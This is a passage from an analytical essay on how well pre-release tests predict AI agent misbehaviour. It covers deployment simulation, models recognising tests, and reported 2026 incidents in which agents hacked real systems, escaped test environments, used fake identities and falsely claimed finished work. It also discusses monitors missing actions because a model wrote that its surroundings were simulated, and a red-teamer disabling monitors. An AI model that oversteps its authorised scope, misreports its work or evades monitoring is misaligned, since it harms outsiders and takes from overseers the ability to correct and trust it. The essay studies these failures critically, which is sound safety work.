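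Other researchers estimate how often a model gives a rare output to one fixed prompt by altering a copy of the model to give that output more often, then correcting for the alteration. If the original model gives the output once in a billion replies and the altered copy gives it once in ten, each occurrence in the copy counts as one hundred-millionth of an event. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies this method to harmful replies. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, verified a version of it for events as rare as one in a billion. For the rarest events, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

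Yang and colleagues want to use the method on agents, but have verified it only on two small language models. The correction becomes less stable as outputs get longer, because small differences between the model and its copy accumulate at every step. The method also requires someone to define the event in advance, so it is much better suited to measuring known dangers than to discovering unknown ones.

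### Replaying real conversations with a new model

OpenAI tries to avoid unrepresentative prompts by reusing what people have already asked. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

1. Draw a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
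3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have another model count each known kind, and use the rates as forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same counting method to real conversations and compare.

The last step makes this the closest AI equivalent of post-audits of roads and power stations. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and lying about tool use. Forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates.

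When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, hateful replies rose from about 11 to 38 per 100,000. The simulation had predicted a smaller rise, to 20. Across 13 cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 12 times, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

The main test used GPT-5.4. Before looking at the outcomes, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that forecasts from their simulation would be more accurate than assuming nothing would change from the previous model. The results did not support it. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was more accurate in 8, though a developer can't know before release which categories those will be. The team had also revised its forecasts after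 GPT-5.4 came out, but before anyone had seen the results.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real software. With a perfect copy of the software, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so engineers may be able to fix much of the problem.

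Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that replaying conversations can reveal a fault nobody thought to test for. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated search would have found it before release if OpenAI had been using the method then. But this is one fairly common fault, found in hindsight, and a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) presents the method as a complement to OpenAI's other tests.

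Because outsiders cannot read private conversations, they have to replay public ones. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) did this with 100,000 WildChat conversations. They predicted real-world misalignment rates to within a factor of about three on average, even though the conversations were two to three years old.

### Forecasts for agents

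Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files, websites and other software. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore used another model to imitate the agent's tools. They worked from about 120,000 records of OpenAI staff using Codex, the company's coding agent.

When the imitator had no extra information, a judge model comparing a real and a simulated run side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the imitator a copy of the code, the original record, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, and the figure rose to 49.5%, almost exactly what guessing would produce. This shows that a simulation of agent work can look real, but the forecasts that Williams and colleagues scored against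 later use were for ChatGPT and covered only the next reply in a conversation.

Sheahan and Carroll's results suggest that success with chat does not carry over easily to agents. In six categories closely connected to agents, such as misrepresenting whether work was finished, errors were about 37 times larger than in the others. About two-thirds of the public conversations contained no more than two messages from the user, so they are unlike most of what agents now do.

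Schwarzer and Niekum applied the extrapolation method to an agent, but only in a toy world where it crosses a grid and avoids traps. About 0.15% of the maps contained many traps. A test set of 96 maps usually included none of these, while the 1,920 maps used to represent deployment included about three. The researchers designed the maps to make the forecast fail, so the experiment illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

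Even tests of realistic office work may not predict one another. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) found that models with no failures on patient-record tickets or refunds often failed on tasks involving confidential fields or planted documents. Claude Opus 5.5 showed the reverse pattern. A hospital that tests an agent on billing work may therefore learn little about how the agent will behave on the wards.

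The study also found that in 290 of the 918 runs with violations, agents falsely claimed to have made a change. The records stay unchanged in these cases, so a company will notice only if someone checks them later. Companies already collect plenty of data on how people use their systems, such as clicks and completed tasks, but *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) points out that these data do not validate the claims developers base on safety benchmarks.

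### How often models recognise a test

A forecast can also fail because the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Researchers can look for this evaluation awareness in the model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it there. They can also show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. This measures what the model can work out when prompted, which is probably more than it considers on its own. A third method is to look for signs of awareness in the model's internal activity.

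Williams and colleagues used the first two methods on GPT-5.2.

| Source of the transcripts | Identified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentioned a safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% |

Replayed conversations look real because everything except the last reply comes from a real conversation. The traditional tests were easy to recognise as tests, often from features such as exam-style questions.

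Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, already affected published results in 2025. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained Claude Sonnet 4.5's low deception rate. According to a passage Willison (2025) quotes from the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, the report published with the model, Anthropic left out the full results of three extreme scenarios because the model had often recognised them as tests.

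System cards from 2026 show that reading a model's reasoning misses much of its awareness of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness* summarises Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which internal measurements suggested that the model suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts. Of individual turns, 6.5% showed awareness only in the internal measurements, 0.8% only in the text and 0.3% in both. Someone reading only the text would have missed about six in seven of the turns with clear signs of awareness.

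In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal activity could largely distinguish tests from real use. This awareness had so far had modest effects on its behaviour. Anthropic also found significant awareness of testing in Claude Mythos 5, some of it unstated. According to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the system card, about 24% of training episodes in coding exercises with a high risk of cheating showed hidden awareness of grading. This awareness affected how the model presented its work more than the code itself. Percentages like this one count different things, such as transcripts, turns and training episodes, so they can't be combined into a trend.

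A model's awareness that it may be in a test can also distort the results in either direction. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), a follow-up to a security incident at the UK AI Security Institute, distinguishes two kinds of awareness. A model that thinks it is facing a safety test may behave unusually well, so the test underestimates the danger. The test can instead overestimate the danger if the model thinks the websites and people around it are simulated, because it may act recklessly when it expects no real harm. In a majority of their runs, most of the models in the study considered whether the services they reached were simulated.

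### What happens when tests look more realistic

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) varied how realistic a test looked. They used Petri, a tool in which one model simulates the user and the environment while another model, the target, responds. In the more realistic version, the first model drafted several messages at every turn, and a copy of the target criticised the drafts and picked the one that looked most like real use.

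To measure realism, the researchers showed the target model two transcripts at a time, one from a test and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. If the model could not tell them apart, it would pick the test half the time.

| Target model | Standard test picked as more realistic | Improved test picked as more realistic | Concerning behaviour in the improved test |
|---|---|---|---|
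| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

Even the improved tests were usually easy to spot. This may be partly because the main comparison used ordinary public chats, which differ from safety tests in subject as well as style. In coding tests, placing the target inside the software that real coding agents use also helped. It raised the figure for Sonnet 4.6 from 9% to 21%, but no other model got above 3%. Combining the two techniques worked better than either alone.

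Realism also changed the kind of misbehaviour testers found. Standard tests often made the harmful request obvious, and Sonnet 4.6 refused it. When the harm was part of routine work, the model went along with it more often. During long tasks, Opus 4.8 more often reported actions it had not taken. GPT-5.5 had sometimes taken drastic steps that nobody requested, but the realistic tests did not recreate the situations that had provoked them.

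These changes do not isolate the effect of a model's awareness that it is being tested, because the realistic tests were also longer and subtler, and sometimes drifted away from the danger they were supposed to test. A model might respond differently to a subtle request even if it never suspected a test. But the results show that a model's score on a standard safety test depends partly on how crudely the testers wrote it.

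Better software cannot remove every clue that a model is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of the dangers it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't do yet. A model could therefore reasonably suspect a test from the task alone. Catastrophic risks are especially hard to test realistically because a catastrophe usually requires an extraordinary situation, which makes the test less convincing.

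### Abilities that testers fail to draw out

Testers can also underestimate a model's risk by trying each prompt too few times. If a dangerous prompt works once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who tries it once will almost certainly see a refusal, while an attacker who tries it 3,000 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Jones and colleagues found in their data that the total risk could be high even when no single prompt worked reliably.

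Testers also find worse behaviour in simulated agent tests when they put in more effort. Ahlqvist and colleagues allowed 235 turns instead of 30 and selected the most concerning result, which was worse than the behaviour they found in either the standard tests or the tests with improved realism. The selected runs were less realistic than the tests with improved realism, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between searching harder and making the tests more realistic.

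Safeguards can hide an ability from outside testers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how hard it is to evaluate Claude Fable 5, which passed some questions to an older model. One testing company found that this happened on about 8% of its tasks, and another recorded refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. A refusal shows that a safeguard worked on that occasion, but not whether the model could have answered. If a model solves 40 of 100 tasks, fails 25 and refuses 35, it might be able to solve anywhere from 40% to 75% of the tasks without the safeguard.

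Improvements after release create a different problem, because the resulting abilities may not have existed during testing. A customer might connect a model to a laboratory database or a better coding tool, and the model can then do things it could not do alone. Replaying old conversations would not reveal these new abilities. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that users of the previous model may never have asked for what a new model's tools make possible.

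### Showing that a danger exists or that it does not

Tests are best at showing that a dangerous capability exists. An agent that breaks into a realistic copy of a company's network without help has that skill, even if it fails elsewhere. It is harder to show that a model tends to behave dangerously, because testers may have provoked the behaviour with a situation that almost never occurs or that the model treated as a simulation.

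If testers fail to elicit a capability, that does not prove the model lacks it. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons.

The weakest inference from tests is that a model that behaves well in them has no dangerous tendency. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that behaviour alone cannot generally distinguish a model that is safe everywhere from one that is safe only when it detects a test. Adding more tests of the same kind would not help, because both models would pass them. More realistic tests, internal measurements and monitoring after release can each reduce this uncertainty, but the studies so far do not show that they eliminate it for long tasks.

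In a recent example, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Without production safeguards, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. That is strong evidence of improvement on this test. But by the rule of three, 100 clean runs would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%, even if the test perfectly resembled real use. Six days after first publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

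## Incidents involving AI agents and what earlier assessments had said

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that AI agents had attacked or entered real computer systems without permission. These incidents allow an informal post-audit of earlier assessments, though a rougher one than for a road project, because developers seldom make predictions precise enough to score.

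### Four Claude incidents and the search that found them

Anthropic measures the hacking skills of its Claude models before release. In a typical exercise, the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. In seven runs, the testers told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The same outside company had built all the exercises involved. In September 2026, Anthropic described the runs as four incidents:

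- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a real security company's database. The library removed the package within an hour.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. This happened across four runs.
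- An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts, then stopped when it concluded that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July. In August, staff gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that was to investigate the incidents, noticed that the search had missed some transcripts. The missed transcripts contained the Opus 4.6 incident, which dated from January.

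Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first stage looked for signs of internet access and selected 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

Few construction projects get follow-up on this scale. But the first stage would have missed any harm that left no sign of internet access, and Anthropic relied on one of its own models to review the remaining transcripts. Seven runs in 481 million, or about one in 69 million, is also not a useful accident rate, because few of the transcripts came from hacking exercises with an open internet connection. The rate in those exercises could be far higher.

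### What Anthropic had written about Mythos 5

Anthropic had described the danger in general terms in the system card for Mythos 5. It wrote that the model sometimes took "reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals", and that the model's internal activity showed awareness that these actions crossed a line. Anthropic still rated the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as intended, as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8 and ahead of most earlier Claude models. On 25 June 2026, it corrected the description of alignment risk in the card's summary from "low" to "very low" to match a later section. Five weeks later, it disclosed the first three incidents.

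The rating may be defensible if it refers only to catastrophic harm, since none of these incidents came close to that. But Anthropic concedes that its pre-release checks did not lead it to expect misbehaviour this severe. This was a failure in scoping the checks, which had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope.

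Anthropic also had a weak warning that it did not act on. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained on tasks that it could not legitimately complete, and was rewarded only for accepting failure. The other did not get this training and scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company now considers omitting the training a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misbehaviour, although it could reasonably have taken such a small gap in test scores for noise at the time.

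### The UK AI Security Institute test

In late July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. This time the testers deliberately gave the models an open internet connection, to see what they could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. The testers also switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking.

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten runs to Mythos 5.

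| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

All the models had internet access, so the testing arrangements alone cannot explain the difference. However, the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its old accounts. This is a small example of emergent risk, because examining one run in isolation would not have shown what the agents could do for one another.

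AISI's security team discovered the problem on 28 July, when general monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Nobody had set up monitoring specifically for the exercise. The team stopped all the runs within an hour, but the unsanctioned actions had started three days earlier.

The most relevant earlier assessment was AISI's own, which had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models. AISI admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought this necessary. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear impossible within the rules, but agents misbehaved in runs without the mistake too.

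AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access and is adding monitoring that can block an agent during a test. It also searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

### Replaying the attack

For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI researchers replayed the worst run with simulated outside services. They summarized the transcript up to just before the model submitted the malicious code. They then added facts suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise, and let the model continue.

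After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it still attacked in every run with 16 additions, so an assessor who had only interviewed the model would have been wrongly reassured. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Reading the model's reasoning might not have helped to catch the malicious package either. Anthropic checked whether the monitor described in its August 2026 risk report would have caught it. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. With the written reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half.

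The researchers also built 100 simulated scenarios to measure how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 8% for Opus 4.8. When Opus 4.8 did not try, it mostly cited practical obstacles rather than the harm. Anthropic had judged the two models comparably aligned. That judgement could be roughly right about their willingness to attack and still badly underestimate the danger, because Mythos 5, the newer model, was better at getting past obstacles. The comparison is imperfect because Opus 4.8 often ran out of room for its working text before finishing.

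In AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra, which never went beyond its authorised target in OpenAI's own test, tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 32% of runs. It usually wrote that the responses it received were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet. But the attacks broke its instructions even inside the simulation, and an assessor relying on OpenAI's 0% result would not have expected them.

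### Why newer Claude models behaved better

Anthropic built its own simulations of the incidents. Its newer models did better than Mythos 5 in both Anthropic's and AISI's simulations, but the rates were very different between the two.

| Model | Any severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Attempt to deliver malicious code (AISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
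| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Two teams simulated the same kind of incident with the same model and got 33% and 0.3%. Much of the gap is probably because Anthropic counted more kinds of action, including faking an identity, and used an automated tester that actively tried to provoke them. Even so, results this far apart mean that neither figure is a good forecast of what the model will do in use.

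Anthropic and AISI disagree less about the cause of the improvement than XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) suggests. In the article, Anthropic credits better training, while AISI suspects that the models were aware of being tested. But Anthropic presents its explanation as a hypothesis, and AISI thinks that training may have helped, though its results can't separate the two causes. The newer Claude models suspected that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which mentioned this possibility in only 2% of runs.

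Anthropic's best evidence is an experiment with two models that branched from the same point in training. The one that received more alignment training scored 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, and the released Mythos 5 scored 4.1. This is good evidence that the extra training changed something, but these scores also came from simulated scenarios, so the model might partly have learned to recognise tests. Records of real use would be more informative.

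Outside testing of the newer model has become harder. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic paused some external hacking tests after the incidents. It is reasonable to pause a test that has harmed outsiders until the testers can contain it, but Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without a check that might have caught problems it missed.

### OpenAI's agents and the Australian Medicare portal

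Also in July, two OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and breached Hugging Face (a site where researchers share AI models) and four other platforms. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), an AI-written entry in the intergovernmental organisation's incident monitor, lists unauthorised access, disruption and the removal of data. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government intelligence and cybersecurity agency, reported that OpenAI had been measuring the models' maximum hacking ability. The agency published this on 24 July, the day before the first unsanctioned action in the UK test. AISI had little time to react, but a warning about agents attacking outsiders was already public.

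On 19 June, an OpenAI agent used inside the company was doing ordinary research on medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health body, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

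| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent entered the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed an inbox for public security tips at Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff noticed the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed the vulnerability | 88 |
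| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach, which is understandable because it was reviewing billions of past runs. The 29-day delay that followed is harder to excuse because OpenAI already knew which government's system its agent had entered. The government added another nine days to the delay. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long, according to the Associated Press' *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). His government has since set up a taskforce and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

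Anthropic said of its own incidents that it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The breach weakens that reassurance because nobody had told the Medicare agent to attack anything, although it was a different company's model. Anthropic's follow-up tests also weaken it. In simulated coding tasks unrelated to hacking, Mythos 5 tried to get past the limits of its environment in 59% of runs.

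### Which incidents become public

Developers decide most of what outsiders learn about these cases. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki for software developers and used it as a message board. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found about 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

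OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees said executives had pressed them to keep quiet; OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so. The company accepted that it should be more open about such incidents (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026) and has promised a framework for reporting them.

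The delay mattered because, as Fortune notes, the events closely resembled those that led to the Hugging Face attack. The nuclear industry missed a similar chance to learn from the stuck valve at Davis-Besse. Prompt disclosure might not have prevented the later attack, since some people at OpenAI already knew about the wiki, but it would have given other companies and testers a reason to check their own agents.

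Selective disclosure also makes comparisons between developers unreliable. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and published what it found, so it may look worse than a company that did not search. Nobody outside the companies knows how many tasks agents complete safely, so even a full list of incidents would not show how often agents cause harm.

The incidents show that agents can deceive people and break into real systems without anyone asking them to attack those particular targets. Under the 1986 NEPA test, an assessor could therefore no longer dismiss these steps toward a catastrophe as conjecture. None of the incidents was itself a catastrophe, so they can't show how likely one is.

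### Sorting the incidents by cause

| Incident | What assessors had said or assumed | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 deletes users' files | OpenAI had warned of potential risks | Risk named but underrated |
| Four Claude incidents | Anthropic had reported milder recklessness; testers assumed there was no internet access | Risk named but underrated, and a testing failure |
| UK AISI test | AISI had judged internet access acceptable for earlier models | Attacks on real people not named, and a testing failure |
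| Hugging Face breach | OpenAI relied on a restricted test environment | Testing failure |
| German wiki and Medicare portal | Unclear | Probably risks not named |

The file deletions are the only case in the table from public use. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), another AI-written entry, describes reports from several developers that the model deleted files and whole databases without permission. OpenAI may have underrated the risk, or judged it accurately and released the model anyway. A documented warning also does little to help customers who never read it.

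The Claude incidents had two causes, a configuration mistake and the models' own behaviour, and Anthropic changed its mind about how much each mattered. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. The later account is more convincing, because the configuration mistake explains how the models got online but not why Opus 4.7 attacked a company that it recognised as real. A developer may find it easier to admit a configuration mistake than a fault in its model, so first explanations of this kind deserve some suspicion.

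AISI had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools, and did not anticipate that they would use it against real people. A longer list of possible harms might have included this, but could easily have missed the next unexpected harm. Anthropic has added simulations of the 2026 incidents to its pre-release tests and expects other gaps to remain. Restricting agents' internet access protects outsiders even from attacks that nobody anticipated, and Anthropic believes that properly isolating the test environments would have prevented its four incidents.

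### Incidents before or outside public release

The Claude incidents happened during Anthropic's pre-release tests. One involved an early version of a model and another a research model for internal use. The Medicare agent was also internal, and lacked the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public models. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation. An assessment that OpenAI or Anthropic finished just before a public launch would have come too late for most of these cases, and might never have covered some of the models.

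In several of these incidents, the testing itself was the hazardous activity, as exploratory drilling was for the *Deepwater Horizon*. An assessment would therefore have to come before anyone lets an agent run for hours with tools and a possible route to outside systems.

According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before giving its staff wider use of agents based on Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5. The most concerning behaviour still appeared only later, during monitored internal use, because long tasks on a network are hard to test in so short a time. The runs in the four Claude incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours each, so the longest would not have finished within a 24-hour review.

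## Developers' risk reports, outside reviews and the laws that require them

A developer can periodically assess everything it runs, instead of assessing each model just before its public launch. Anthropic published two such assessments in 2026. The second, the August *Risk Report*, is 186 pages long.

Anthropic's report came out on 14 August and covers the company's models as of 15 July. Its misalignment section focuses on Mythos 5, which customers were already using, and Model 2, a slightly more capable internal model that Anthropic has no plans to release. Because the report covers models already in use, it is closer to a periodic safety inspection than to an impact assessment. It was also soon out of date, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 after the cut-off.

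The report covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development (R&D), and chemical and biological weapons. Misalignment here means a model with extensive access inside an organisation tampers with that organisation's systems or decisions, making serious harm more likely later. Anthropic describes eight ways this could happen. A model might hold back effort on safety research in general, or sabotage particular experiments. It might plant flaws in code or in training data that help a future model misbehave. It might copy itself to outside computers, or keep running unnoticed on Anthropic's own. It might do similar damage inside another AI developer or a major government.

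### The argument that misalignment risk is low

Anthropic's case consists of eight claims.

| Claim | What it mainly rests on |
|---|---|
| Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving signs | Tests |
| The expected harm from known misalignment is low | Experience of how models have misbehaved, and judgement about how much worse it could get |
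| Unknown severe misalignment that shows up in most situations is very unlikely | Experience with earlier models, experiments, alignment tests, and judgement about what training produces |
| The expected harm from unknown severe misalignment limited to certain contexts is low | The same evidence, which is weaker here, and judgement that models cannot yet complete all the necessary steps |
| Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from known or context-limited misalignment | Tests of monitoring, and judgement about how a model would go about causing harm |
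| Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | Judgement |
| The threat modelling is sufficient | Judgement that the eight pathways cover what matters |
| The risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Judgement that it would be hard to hide and that few people have a motive |

The claims combine to give the risk from each kind of misalignment, which is roughly the chance that it exists times the harm it would do unchecked times the chance that safeguards fail. Anthropic states the levels in words such as "low" and "very unlikely", so the numbers below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

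| Kind of misalignment | Chance it exists | Chance of catastrophe if unchecked | Chance safeguards fail | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Certain | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Unknown, in most situations | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Unknown, in certain contexts | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 200,000 |

The total is about 1 in 15,000. But several of these numbers depend on the claim about covert capabilities. If a model can hide what it is doing, the absence of bad behaviour in tests is much weaker evidence that it is safe, and monitoring is less likely to stop it. For such a model, the total would rise to about 1 in 480, or 32 times as much, if the chance of pervasive misalignment were 1 in 50, the chance of context-limited misalignment were 1 in 5, and safeguards failed nine times out of ten.

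The claim therefore depends heavily on how well anyone can test for covert capabilities, and such tests can miss an ability that a model has. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* supported a similar claim with tests of whether Claude Opus 4.6 could sabotage work unnoticed, hide messages in its output, or reason without writing its reasoning down.

METR, which investigated some of the 2026 incidents, also tested the monitoring by having one of its researchers spend weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model. According to METR (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the attempt almost at once if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do what the researcher did. This is good evidence about a model that has to plan its deception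 in writing, but weaker evidence about a model like Mythos 5, whose written reasoning misled a monitor in the malicious package incident.

Anthropic's argument about safeguards assumes that a model trying to cause reversible harm would probably try many times. It also assumes that some attempts would happen where monitors can see them, and that staff would detect at least one and act on it. Even a monitor that flags each action only 1% of the time has a 95% chance of flagging at least one of 300 actions, if the actions are independent. But a reviewer might dismiss a single flag if the model's explanation sounds reasonable, and whatever causes the monitor to miss one action may cause it to miss them all. The argument also doesn't cover harm that takes only one attempt, such as a model copying itself to a computer that Anthropic doesn't control. Anthropic makes a separate case for such irreversible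 threats.

Anthropic also reasons from experience that its new models probably aren't severely misaligned, because earlier models trained in similar ways did not turn out to be. But Mythos 5 behaved much worse than Opus 4.8 in UK AISI's simulations, so earlier models may be a poor guide to new ones. Anthropic also deliberately trained some models to misbehave and found the results easy to detect, but it became less confident in this reassurance after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

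The claim that the threat modelling is sufficient is the hardest to check, because nobody can test whether a list of pathways is complete. Anthropic's staff tried to think of every important pathway and believe they did. An honest list is still useful, even if it may have gaps.

### What the report admits

Anthropic acknowledges four limitations: models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, they might recognise tests more often than it thinks, and context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects. These limitations concern the most important parts of the argument. For example, if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, both the alignment tests and the record of earlier models are weaker evidence.

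The report also describes some of Anthropic's own mistakes. Mowshowitz (2026), discussing the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that agents with access to sensitive resources once ran unmonitored, and that some training put pressure on models' written reasoning. That pressure matters for monitoring because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to write reasoning that looks harmless.

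Anthropic published the report before reviewing the transcripts from the UK AISI test. The report included Claude's review of the assessment. A model may well spot gaps in an argument, but Claude is an odd choice to review a report on whether Claude models can be trusted.

### Ratings that moved

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from this kind of misalignment "very low but not negligible". In a later report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the overall risk very low but higher than for previous models, and concluded that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards. In August, Anthropic raised the rating to "low", seven weeks after correcting the Mythos 5 system card to read "very low".

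Anthropic deserves credit for allowing its risk rating to go up. But a later auditor could not tell whether the rating was accurate, because a year without a catastrophe is consistent with a risk that was "very low", "low" or considerably higher.

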